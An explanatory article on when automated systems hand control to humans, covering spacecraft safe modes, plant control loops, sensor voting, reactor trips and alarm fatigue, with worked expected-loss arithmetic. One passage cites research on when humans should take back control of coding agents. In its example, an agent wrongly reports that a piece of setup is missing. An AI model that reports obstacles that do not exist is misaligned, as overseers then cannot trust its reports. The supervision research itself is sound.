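# Transfer of control in semi-autonomous systems: why automation hands over to a human, and when it need not

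## What a transfer of control is, and when one is unnecessary

In a semi-autonomous system, a machine and a human share control of a task. Examples include autopilots, automated chemical plants, insulin pumps and partly self-driving cars. In *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein formally define such a system as a decision process involving chance that an agent and a human both explicitly control, and they ask how control can pass between the two quickly, safely and smoothly. A transfer of control, or handover, is the moment when the automated system stops acting on its own and a human has to act or decide. Control also passes the other way, as when a pilot engages the autopilot, but most of the difficulty is in transferring it from machine to human.

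The New Horizons space probe went through such a handover on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reported the explanation that project manager Glen Fountain gave two days later. The main computer was writing the flyby commands to flash memory while compressing earlier observations, and the two jobs together overloaded the processor. The onboard software switched to the backup computer and put the probe into safe mode, in which, according to NASA, it drops its planned activities, keeps its antenna pointed at Earth and waits for instructions from mission control. Controllers lost the signal and found it again within 90 minutes. Each exchange between Earth and the probe then took nine hours. Observations resumed on 7 July, by which time the mission had lost 30 of the 496 planned between 4 July and the end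 of the close approach.

Had the same overload happened a week later, during the flyby, the probe would have continued its work without waiting for people on Earth. *A midsummer classic*, in The Space Review, reports that the engineers had disabled safe mode for those days. After a fault, the probe would switch to its backup computer and request help while continuing to carry out its commands. Fountain estimated that the interruption would last about seven minutes, and his team had scheduled repeats of the most valuable observations far enough apart that one interruption would not affect them all.

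### From fault to recovery

A handover has six steps. It begins with a fault, which here means any condition, inside the machine or around it, that the system cannot handle. The second step is detection, when a sensor or program registers the fault. The third is the trigger, the condition that starts the handover, usually a measured value crossing a threshold. The system then issues a takeover request, a sound, light, message or vibration that signals the human to take control. The human responds by noticing the request, working out what is happening, and acting. The last step is the return to automatic operation. Many systems use a stricter threshold for returning to automatic operation than for leaving it, a technique called hysteresis, so that a reading near the limit does not make them switch back and forth.

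*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of vibrating cues for drivers, attributes takeover requests in automated cars to hardware or software malfunctions and to situations outside the system's limits, such as a deer on the road or bad weather. The conditions within those limits, including road type, speed and weather, make up the system's operational design domain. A car can often predict that it is about to leave that domain, for example when the end of a motorway is on the map, but it can seldom predict a malfunction.

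Any of these steps can fail. If nothing detects the fault, or if the threshold for a handover is too high, the automation carries on when the situation needs a human, and the handover is missed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an influential paper on process plants, describes one way this happens. An automatic controller corrects for a developing failure as it would for any other disturbance, which hides the trend until it is beyond control. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Each participant drove twice, once watching only the road and its signs, and once also doing a search task on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task, drivers took longer to regain control and strayed out of their lane more often.

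*The road to automated driving* (Martens and van den Beukel, 2013) distinguishes transitions that the automation initiates from those that an operator initiates. Bainbridge, for example, knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. The question of whether a handover was necessary applies mainly to transitions that the automation initiates, because a designer has chosen their trigger in advance.

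Handovers also differ in what they pass to the human. Some pass over the action itself, so that the driver must take the wheel or the operator must hold the pressure steady by hand. Others pass over only a decision, and the machine resumes once the human answers yes or no. A request to take the wheel must be met in the time the process allows, since the car keeps moving while the driver looks up. A request for confirmation can usually wait, but it causes delay and takes attention, and it typically fails when someone says yes without looking. Bainbridge thought it inappropriate for a computer to give instructions to an operator who merely acts as a transducer, turning one signal into another, because the computer could equally well activate a more reliable device. People who always give a confirmation when asked are in nearly the same position as that operator.

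Machine-learning researchers study how decisions are handed over as deferral, in which a classifier decides the clear cases and leaves the uncertain ones to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) reviews the long history of this work and studies how to set two thresholds on the classifier's score. Much of the arithmetic below has a counterpart in that paper.

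### When a handover is unnecessary

A handover is unnecessary if, on the information available at the time, its expected loss was no lower than that of the best option without the human. Engineers call such an option a fallback, a word that also covers what the system does while it waits for the human. The automation may continue as before, continue with fewer functions or tighter limits (degraded operation), or stop. For example, a plant may shut itself down, or a car may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, halting in a place that its software judges safe. The comparison matters because, as Merat and Louw note, safety may suffer when a person resumes a task that the system was managing well.

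A false trigger or a non-critical fault can cause an unnecessary handover. In a false trigger, there is no fault or hazard, but something such as dirt on a lens or a shadow across the road pushes a reading over the threshold. A non-critical fault is real, but the automation could have handled it by continuing, continuing with reduced functions, or stopping safely. The failure of one of three identical sensors is an example, provided that the same cause has not also disabled the others (a common-cause failure).

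In the remaining kind, the need is real, but the system signals it at the wrong time or in the wrong form. Martens and van den Beukel consider a car that hands back control because it cannot brake hard enough to prevent a collision. A driver who has been idle for an hour goes from low arousal to high momentary stress, and will very probably fail to take over safely. The car needed a human some seconds earlier, and by the time of the request it would do at least as well to keep braking by itself. An example of the wrong form is a loud alarm demanding immediate control when a message at the next stop would have been enough.

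Investigators apply these labels once they know the facts, whereas the definition depends on the evidence the system had when it made its choice, so the two judgements often differ. NASA concluded that New Horizons had suffered no hardware or software fault, only a hard-to-detect timing flaw in its command sequence, and in hindsight the interruption looks unnecessary. But on 4 July the evidence available to the onboard software was that the processor had become overloaded while storing the commands on which the whole flyby depended, and on that evidence handing over was sound. Stopping also lost little science. Alan Stern, the mission's principal investigator, put the loss, weighted by scientific value, at far less than one percent, and part of it came from his own decision to give up distant observations so that the team could concentrate on the flyby.

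A car that keeps driving despite a doubtful reading may have taken a bad risk, even if it arrives unharmed. Similarly, a single false trigger doesn't prove that the trigger was set badly. Whether it was depends on how many false triggers occur for each true one, and on what is at stake.

### Why rare faults produce mostly false triggers

Suppose a system meets one dangerous fault in 1,000 hours of operation. Its detector catches 99% of such faults and also raises 20 false triggers in the same period. The system then makes 20.99 handovers on average, of which 0.99 are for a real danger. The trigger's precision, the share of its handovers in which the situation needed a human, is 0.99/20.99, or about 4.7%, so about 20 of every 21 handovers are unnecessary.

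This detector is fairly good. If it takes one reading a second, it takes 3.6 million readings in those 1,000 hours and gives a false trigger on one in 180,000 of them. Its precision is low because harmless seconds outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces far more false triggers than true detections. Catching all of the dangerous faults instead of 99% would leave the precision below 5%. Halving the false triggers would raise it to 9%. If engineers made the rest of the system ten times safer, so that it met one dangerous fault in 10,000 hours, the same detector would have a precision of about 0.5%, and the person answering its takeover requests would find a smaller share of them justified.

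Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because car collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of warnings would precede a true collision, even though engineers had built detectors with high detection rates and low false alarm rates. They added that drivers dislike false warnings. Experiments have since measured how people come to answer alarms late or not at all.

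### A rule for handing over

Low precision alone does not condemn a trigger. To decide whether 4.7% is good enough, one has to compare what happens with the human and without. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed doing this by expected value: take the error rates of the human and of the automation, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of each outcome, and choose whichever does better on average. A compact version for a single handover needs five quantities:

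- p, the chance that the automation fails if it continues
- L, the loss if it does fail
- c, the cost of interrupting, in time, attention or halted work
- h1, the chance that the human mishandles a real problem
- h0, the chance that the handover itself causes the loss when nothing was wrong

If the automation continues, the expected loss is pL. If it hands over, somebody pays c in any case. With probability p the problem is real, and the human fails to prevent the loss with probability h1. With probability 1 − p there was no problem, and the handover creates one with probability h0. The expected loss of handing over is therefore c + p·h1·L + (1 − p)·h0·L. Setting this below pL, dividing by L and collecting the terms in p gives the condition for handing over:

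p > (c/L + h0) / (1 − h1 + h0)

Suppose c = 50 in any currency, h1 = 0.2 and h0 = 0.0001. If a failure would cost 1,000,000, the system should hand over as soon as the chance of failure exceeds about 0.02%. If a failure would cost 1,000, the threshold is about 6.3%. The trigger from the previous example has a precision of 4.7%, so if every dangerous fault leads to the loss unless somebody intervenes, it justifies a handover in the first case but not in the second.

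| | L = 1,000,000 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for p | about 0.02% | about 6.3% |
| Expected loss per trigger if the automation continues | about 47,200 | about 47 |
| Expected loss per trigger if it hands over | about 9,600 | about 60 |
| False triggers worth accepting for each true one | about 5,300 | about 15 |

Twenty false triggers for each true one are worth accepting only if the true one prevents a serious loss. A pilot and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner could both tolerate that rate of interruption, but only the pilot would benefit enough to justify it.

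Suppose a designer raises the trigger's threshold, with the other figures unchanged, and this cuts false triggers from 20 to 5 per 1,000 hours but lowers the detection rate from 99% to 80%. Precision triples to about 14%, but missed handovers become twenty times as frequent. With L at 1,000,000, the change reduces losses from needless interruptions by about 2,250 and increases losses from missed faults by about 152,000. With L at 1,000, the reduction is about 750 and the increase about 140. A designer who wanted fewer nuisance alarms and looked only at precision would approve the change in both settings.

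Research on robots shows the same pattern with measured error rates. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) has a robot act when its uncertainty is below a threshold and defer otherwise, and looks for the threshold with the lowest expected cost. As the cost of an error rises from half the cost of a deferral to 20 times that cost, the best threshold falls from 1.0, at which the robot accepts all of its own predictions, to 0.236, at which it defers often. The method does not estimate either cost, so the practitioner has to supply both and can bias the result. A manufacturer that is held responsible for missed faults but does not pay for the user's lost time has reason to enter a large error cost L and a deferral cost c close to zero, which makes very frequent requests optimal by the manufacturer's own accounting.

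Solving the condition for c gives the highest cost per interruption at which a trigger is still worth having. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a similar break-even for human review of a classifier's ambiguous cases. Sending them to an expert lowers the total expected cost if the cost per review is below a critical value. In the example with L at 1,000, the break-even for c is about 38, so cutting c from 50 to 35, say by replacing a full stop with a brief query, would make the same imprecise trigger worth having. Lowering c does not bring the threshold to zero, however, because part of the threshold comes from h0, the risk that the handover itself does the damage. With L at 1,000,000, h0 accounts for two thirds of it.

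### The human gets the hard cases

The most doubtful number in the example is h1 = 0.2, which implies that a person who takes over in a real emergency puts things right four times out of five. Bainbridge's paper is largely an argument that automation erodes this ability. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates what can be automated and leaves the operator "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that includes rare and difficult tasks. Physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may set the process oscillating on taking over. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from an automatic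 controller at an alarm doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having had less practice than average.

All of this raises h1 in the rule. If the human mishandles nine real problems in ten instead of two, the threshold for L = 1,000 rises from 6.3% to about 50%. At h1 = 1 it exceeds 100%, so no evidence of danger could justify a handover. New Horizons came near that limit during the flyby. A question and its answer took nine hours, so nobody on Earth could have helped in time, and the interruption would have lost the observations the probe was built to make.

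Having the operator monitor the system does not solve this problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, so the operator still depends on the trigger.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares handing over to the human only with continuing regardless, and there is often a better alternative. In the example with L at 1,000,000, handing over has an expected loss of about 9,600 per trigger, far better than continuing, but a safe automatic stop with an expected loss of 500, including its own risks, would be better than either. A handover can therefore pass the test and still be unnecessary. For process plants, Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple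 and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't simply be shut down. It must be stabilized, and a person can do that only if there is time to think. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

The rule also treats each moment as separate from the last, although errors may come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested this on logs of coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision. In one session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong path and later wrongly reported that a piece of setup was missing. Across 78 held-out sessions, a model with a memory of earlier incidents predicted the timing of the next ones better than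 a matched model without it. Those sessions held only 52 incidents, the labels were provisional, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. If the pattern holds, a trigger based only on the present reading will underestimate p just after an error, when a handover is most useful. Yan and colleagues also penalize every switch between human and machine, which discourages rapid alternation. Planning models of this sort can compute when to hand over and when to hand back across a whole task.

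Handovers also affect one another through the human. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases the automation refers at once, so the system has to choose all its referrals together. A case worth referring on its own may not be worth adding to a batch of nine others. Over longer periods, a run of false triggers teaches people to discount the next request, which raises h1. But Bainbridge remarked that an operator who deals with frequent alarms throughout the day gets a lot of experience controlling the process and thinking about it, which lowers h1. An operator whom the system almost never calls avoids the false triggers but also misses the practice, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

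## Process plants that drop to manual control or shut down without need

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and power stations. A typical plant has between 500 and 5,000 automatic controllers, according to *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, by Desborough and Miller, who worked for the control-system maker Honeywell. Any of these controllers can stop adjusting its valve, and an operator then has to take over. A separate protective system can shut down the whole process, and people then have to find the cause and restart the process. A faulty instrument can trigger either handover while the process is running normally.

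### How a controller gives up its valve

Most of these controllers run a feedback loop. In a fired heater, for example, a sensor measures the temperature of the fluid leaving the heater, and the controller compares it with a target, the setpoint. If the fluid is too cool, the controller opens the fuel valve a little, reads the temperature again and corrects again. In a survey of more than 11,000 loops that Desborough and Miller cite, 97% used the same algorithm, known as PID, which sets the valve by adding three terms:

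valve position = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the difference between the setpoint and the measurement. An engineer tunes the three constants to the process. The first term responds to the present error, the second removes an error that persists, and the third damps rapid changes.

All three terms depend on the measurement. If a thermocouple (an electrical temperature sensor) breaks and its reading jumps to the top of the scale, the controller cuts the fuel to a heater that was working normally. Control systems therefore check a reading before they use it. Many instruments send their reading as a current, from 4 milliamps at the bottom of the scale to 20 at the top. The system treats a current too far outside that range as bad. A common response is mode shedding, in which the controller switches itself to manual and freezes its output at the last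 value, so the valve stays where it is until an operator moves it.

In *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), a column in the trade magazine *Control*, John Rezabek describes how a controller's switch to manual nearly destroyed a heater. During the plant's start-up, the heater's fuel gas varied from something close to natural gas to a much richer mixture, so the same valve opening could give very different amounts of heat. When the measured temperature went above the top of the scale, the controller switched to manual and held its last output. That output supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and nobody noticed because they were busy with the start-up.

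The reading had gone off the scale because the heater was too hot, but a broken thermocouple can produce the same signal. Freezing the valve is sensible if the sensor has failed but dangerous if the heater really is too hot. If the controller had continued, it would have cut the fuel, which at worst would have interrupted the start-up. The handover was therefore unnecessary and more dangerous than letting the controller continue. In the rule for handing over, h1 (the chance that the human mishandles a real problem) was close to 1 because nobody knew that they now had to control the valve.

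Rezabek traces many such handovers to a default setting. Engineers tell the control system what range to expect from an instrument, and at start-up they may guess wrong. Older digital instruments kept reporting accurately beyond the configured range, up to the physical limit of the sensor. Later ones label such a reading "uncertain", although it is still accurate, and the controller switches to manual unless someone has selected the "use uncertain as good" option. An engineer who replaces a 1999 instrument with a 2024 model can therefore introduce a new cause of handover without changing the control logic. The engineers who knew about the option have often retired, and Rezabek doubts that the network specialists who now look after many control systems know it exists.

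Other equipment has a different default. According to Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, the transmitter's built-in controller switches to manual on a bad input only if someone has selected that option. Whether a fault leads to a handover may therefore depend on the brand of instrument and on one setting.

### What to do with a bad reading

An engineer can choose in advance how a control loop responds to a fault. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* describes one menu of responses to faults in the controller's output signal and another for faults in the measurement. The output can hold its last value or move to a preset one, and the loop can stay in its present mode or go to manual.

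Holding the last value suits a process that drifts slowly or a signal that drops out for a few seconds. Suppose a tank is 60 degrees below its temperature limit and, with the valve frozen, could warm by at most 2 degrees a minute. An operator then has half an hour to deal with the fault. At 20 degrees a minute, the operator would have three minutes to notice the alarm, work out which instrument to believe, and act. Freezing the valve is a poor choice for a heater whose fuel varies in quality.

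A substitute measurement keeps the loop running, so no handover takes place. It can come from a second sensor or from an estimate based on other readings, provided that the same fault has not spoilt the substitute too. This requires extra equipment and programming. In *ai fault out cv value problem*, a thread on a user forum of the automation company Emerson, an engineer wanted a fail-over value to reach his controller when a transmitter failed. When he pulled the fuse to test this, the old value froze and the blocks downstream stopped working. He was advised to write custom logic in a calculation block. Handing the valve to an operator takes the engineer much less work.

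Shedding to manual makes sense if the operator has time to think and no preset response would be right in most cases. The operator can check neighbouring gauges, call a technician and judge whether the sensor or the process is at fault. It makes less sense for a signal that comes and goes. In *pid block bad pv status*, another thread on the same forum, an engineer reports that a controller drops to manual whenever its flow meter gives a bad status and returns to automatic as soon as the status clears. He wanted it to stay in automatic, but the documented setting for this had not worked. If the fault lasts only seconds, an operator has no time to do anything useful with the valve. An option in Rockwell's menu latches the change until someone resets it, which stops the switching back and forth but can leave the loop in manual long after the fault has cleared if people forget to reset it.

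Where a frozen valve could cause damage faster than a person can react, the safest response is to move it to a preset safe position or shut the equipment down. For the fired heater, this would have meant reducing or cutting off its fuel. The plant loses production each time the thermocouple breaks, so this choice works best with more than one thermocouple.

### Loops that stay in manual

Desborough and Miller reported on 26,000 PID controllers from many process industries. An algorithm rated 16% of them excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. It classed the other 36% as "open loop", meaning that the controller was in manual or had its output stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the recorded period. The International Society of Automation cites a similar estimate that 30% of controllers are in manual, which the consultant Ender drew from projects at hundreds of plants. It adds that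 a British government programme in 2001 found these loops to be a primary source of operational losses.

The figures are at least 25 years old, and both surveys came from companies that sell control services. The figures also don't measure unnecessary handovers. Some of the loops were rightly in manual, such as a bypass controller that a plant uses only at start-up. Desborough and Miller found that many of the loops in manual were obsolete or couldn't be closed because of a problem in operating the plant. A controller that shed to manual last night and one that an operator switched off a year ago fall into the same category, so the figures don't show what share was due to shedding.

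Operators also switch loops to manual because the automation performs badly. Control Station's *Using Mode Changes to Uncover Tuning Issues*, a software vendor's article, points to tuning constants that work at one production rate and fail at another. In a typical scenario given by Desborough and Miller, a night-shift operator retunes a controller to run the plant at maximum output. The day shift, unaware of the change, is trying to save energy and gets repeated alarms from the controller. The day operator eventually puts it in manual, loses some energy efficiency, and spends the rest of the shift adjusting the valve by hand, which distracts from other duties. The interruption cost c in the rule for handing over is usually small for one loop, but one operator may bear it for many loops at once.

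### Voting between sensors

When a loop fails badly enough, a protective system takes over. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *What is a Reactor Trip and How Does it Protect the Plant?* (2012) after the Salem and Browns Ferry nuclear plants shut down automatically on consecutive days. The note explains that a reactor shuts itself down, or trips, when a reading such as coolant temperature, pressure or power passes a safe limit, so a trip means the plant is working as intended. For the first minutes of an emergency, this is the reliable automatic response that Bainbridge asked for, and no human has to do anything. People take over afterwards to find the cause and restart the plant.

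A broken sensor can cause a needless trip. Suppose a single sensor gives false shutdown signals at a rate of s per year. A plant with one sensor, an arrangement called one out of one (1oo1), then has s false shutdowns a year.

If a second sensor is added and either one can stop the plant (1oo2), a real danger goes undetected only when both have failed. But either can also cause a false shutdown, so the rate of false shutdowns doubles from s to 2s.

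Two out of three (2oo3) avoids most of this. Three sensors produce a first false signal at a rate of 3s, which does not stop the plant but starts a repair lasting a time r. A shutdown follows only if one of the other two sensors gives a false signal before the repair is complete, and the chance of that is about 2s × r. Multiplying the two gives:

3s × 2sr = 6s²r

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) and *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* (Lundteigen and Rausand) give the same formula for the rate of false shutdowns. If each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years (s = 0.1 a year) and a repair takes 24 hours (r = 24/8,760 of a year), a plant with one sensor has 0.1 false shutdowns a year. With two sensors, either of which can shut it down, it has 0.2. With three sensors, two of which must agree, it has about 0.00016, or one in about 6,000 years. Requiring agreement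 keeps a single false signal from shutting down the plant, and airliners compare several airspeed sensors for much the same reason.

The comparison also depends on the chance that the system fails to act when it should. Let d be the rate at which a sensor fails in a way that stays hidden until the next test, and T the time between tests. The probability that a given sensor has failed grows from zero just after a test to about dT just before the next one, so it averages dT/2. The probability that two given sensors have both failed grows as the square of the time since the test, and averages (dT)²/3. A 2oo3 system fails if any two of its three sensors fail. There are three such pairs, so the system's average probability of failure is three times as large, or (dT)². Lundteigen and Rausand derive these expressions in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* and use a rate of one failure per million hours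 with a yearly test, which makes dT about 0.0088.

### One cause, several failures

These formulas assume that sensors fail independently, but the same frost, calibration error or blocked pipe can affect all three. The usual correction treats a fixed share of failures as common-cause failures. With a share of 5%, common causes produce 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 false shutdowns a year in the 2oo3 system. Independent failures add about 0.00015, so nearly all the remaining false shutdowns come from common causes.

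| Arrangement | False shutdowns a year, independent sensors | The same with 5% common cause | Chance of failing to act, independent sensors | The same with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 1oo2 | 0.2 | about 0.2 | 0.000026 | 0.00024 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00016 | about 0.005 | 0.000077 | 0.00029 |

With independent sensors, 1oo2 is a third as likely as 2oo3 to miss a real danger, so a cautious designer might accept its false shutdowns. When the calculation includes common-cause failures, that advantage shrinks to about a fifth, while 1oo2 still stops the plant nearly 40 times as often. Control's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas* reports that a study at a Petronas plant found poor availability with 1oo2 transmitters and better results with 2oo3, but that the plant used 1oo2 where it met the safety requirements.

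The 5% may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed a common-cause share of 15% for pressure, level, temperature and flow transmitters, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. Their data concern hidden dangerous failures, and Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the share for false trips can differ, because a cause that jams a valve open will not make it close by mistake. If 15% applied to false signals, the 2oo3 figure would be about 0.015 a year, still well below that of a single sensor.

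Voting also does little to stop a false signal that comes from outside the instruments. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples are a reflection of the sun that a detector registers as fire, and a real flame from welding. Three identical detectors facing the same way would probably all react to either.

### What an unneeded shutdown costs

EPRI Journal's *A New Tool to Address 'Single Point Vulnerabilities'* (2019) estimates that a US nuclear plant loses about $3 million in revenue when it shuts down for three days to repair an easily fixed component. At that rate, the false shutdowns in the example cost $300,000 a year with one sensor, about $600,000 with 1oo2 and about $15,000 with 2oo3, so a third sensor would pay for itself unless it were very expensive. For refineries and chemical plants, *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown*, an article from the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, puts the cost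 of an unnecessary shutdown at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A shutdown can itself be dangerous, although the standards class a false trip as a "safe failure". Emerson's *making refinery safety a top priority* says that refineries spend less than 10% of their time around start-ups and shutdowns, but that 20 to 30% of process safety incidents happen then. If this is right, an incident is at least two to four times as likely in an hour around a start-up or shutdown as in an hour of steady running. Emerson sells equipment that prevents false trips, so it has an interest in the figure, but independent researchers describe the same hazard. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) notes that unplanned reactor shutdowns put extreme stresses on equipment and so raise the risk of a serious accident. This risk is h0 in the rule for handing over.

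Ye writes that operators gradually stop trusting a protective function that trips for no reason, and may bypass it temporarily or permanently. A function that trips too readily can therefore end up giving less protection than one with a higher threshold.

Some plants avoid the shutdown by giving the automation time to recover. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, describes a steam system at a British refinery where two supplies of spray water cool the steam. If one supply failed, the other could still cool the medium-pressure steam to 230°C, well below the 280°C limit, but only after the controller had increased the remaining supply's flow. An immediate trip would have stopped the system for a fault it could handle, and recovery could take several shifts because the pipes must cool and warm slowly. The engineers simulated the failure and proposed a delayed trip with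 two set points to give the controller time to deal with the less severe failures.

### Reactors that tripped during tests

Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues (2012), in *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience*, looked for avoidable shutdowns in the records of US nuclear plants. They judged that a better system or procedure might have prevented 96, about a quarter, of the 383 reactor trips between January 2007 and July 2012. Most of the 96 began with a real but non-critical fault, a technician's mistake or a test. Feedwater control, which regulates the water supply to the steam generators, caused 26 of the 96, and 22 of these began with a failed electronic component.

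In 41 of the 96 trips, operators had taken manual control of a system that normally runs automatically. In 16 of the 26 feedwater cases, they were controlling the flow by hand or trying to. A control loop failed, an operator took over the valve, the water level went out of range and the reactor tripped, as Bainbridge had warned could happen. These figures don't give a value for h1, because the researchers counted only events that ended in a trip and not the occasions when operators held the level steady. Quinn and colleagues recommended redundant electronic controllers for the feedwater valves, and automatic power reductions when a feedwater pump fails, so that the plant can continue at lower power without a quick human response.

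The protective systems themselves caused another 16 trips, 15 of them during testing or maintenance. Testing makes a false trip more likely because technicians often put a channel in the tripped state before testing it. Many reactors shut down when two of four channels vote to trip, so a vote from any one of the other three is then enough. By the voting formulas, with s = 0.1 and independent sensors, the false-trip rate during the test is roughly 900 times higher, rising from about 0.0003 to 0.3 a year. At the Braidwood plant in Illinois in 2009, a momentary spike on one channel stopped the reactor because another channel was in the tripped state for a test. The investigators could not find the cause of the spike, and they named the design of the protection system as the root cause of the shutdown.

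Five of the 16 trips also involved an earlier false signal that nobody had noticed. The formula 6s²r assumes that repair starts at once. If a first false signal stays hidden for six months, r is half a year and the 2oo3 rate becomes 0.03 a year, about 180 times the original figure. Quinn and colleagues suggested an indicator that shows the half-completed vote, which would be a cheap remedy. Many plants now bypass a channel during a test instead of tripping it, so two-out-of-four voting becomes two-out-of-three for a limited time.

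Emergency shutdowns, or trips, of US reactors fell from 77 in 2010 to 38 in 2017, according to EPRI Journal, which credits the industry's search for single components whose failure can stop a plant. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, provides the database for this search, so it is partly crediting its own work. Components that nobody had recognized as critical still caused half of the shutdowns in 2017.

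### How many alarms an operator can answer

When a loop sheds to manual, an alarm usually serves as the takeover request. Desborough and Miller list an abnormal control mode among the alarms that plants commonly configure, along with high and low readings, rapid changes and frozen outputs. Alarms are easy to add, so plants tend to have too many, often with badly chosen limits. In an incident, dozens may go off together in an alarm flood, and the operator can no longer tell which one points to the cause. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

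EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, rates an average of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2, an American standard, sets a similar target of about 150 alarms a day for each operator, with about 300 as the most that is manageable. It treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as the start of a flood. These targets are averages for planning and don't help an operator judge which alarms to believe. They also allow very few alarms per loop. If an operator looks after 500 loops, one alarm from each loop every three and a half days uses up the whole allowance of one every ten minutes.

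### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this question in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again, while measuring signs of fear such as heart rate. The second threat produced a weaker reaction. His experiments concern fear of pain, which is quite different from what motivates a person watching gauges.

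In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton ran an experiment under conditions closer to those of a control room. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. The others responded to nearly all or nearly none. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if the alarms sound alike. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time, whereas someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The best policy depends on how bad each kind of error is, as in the rule for handing over, and it is usually to answer every alarm of a given kind or none.

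Later researchers distinguished two habits that false alarms and misses might weaken. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to assume that all is well when it is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, with people flying simulated drones under a heavy workload. One group had no automatic monitor of the drone's systems, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The results broadly fitted the theory.

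*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports on 32 students who performed a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automatic aid. Misses lowered only reliance, which is trust in the aid's silence. False alarms lowered both reliance and compliance, which is responding to the aid's alarms, and they hurt overall performance more. They lowered reliance even though the aid's silence was no less reliable. This is an argument against lowering an alarm threshold just to be safe. The evidence is limited because the aids in these experiments were wrong far more often than most industrial instruments, and the participants had no stake in a real plant.

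Field evidence is more reassuring. In 2009, Wickens and other researchers reported on 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In a laboratory task, people searched for mines with advice from a machine and from another person. Raising the machine's false-alarm rate did not change how much they trusted it.

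The air traffic controllers could check an alert against the aircraft on their radar screens, so they could recognize a false one quickly. Many plant operators have no such check. When a heater's only thermocouple reads at the top of its scale and triggers an alarm, the operator would need a second thermocouple to tell a hot heater from a broken sensor.

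## Airliners whose autopilot disconnects when airspeeds disagree

Unlike the heater with its single thermocouple, the Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three probes and three computers, so one faulty reading stands out against the other two. On 1 June 2009, on Air France flight AF 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals probably obstructed all three of an A330's probes within seconds of one another. The autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation authority, the BEA, explained the sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

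### How an aircraft measures its speed

Airspeed is an aircraft's speed relative to the air around it, and the lift of the wings depends on it. A Pitot probe, a small tube that faces forward, measures the pressure of the oncoming air (total pressure). Other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air (static pressure). The faster the aircraft flies, the larger the difference between the two. At low speeds the relation is:

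speed = √(2 × (total pressure − static pressure) / air density)

At higher speeds the computers also allow for the compression of the air.

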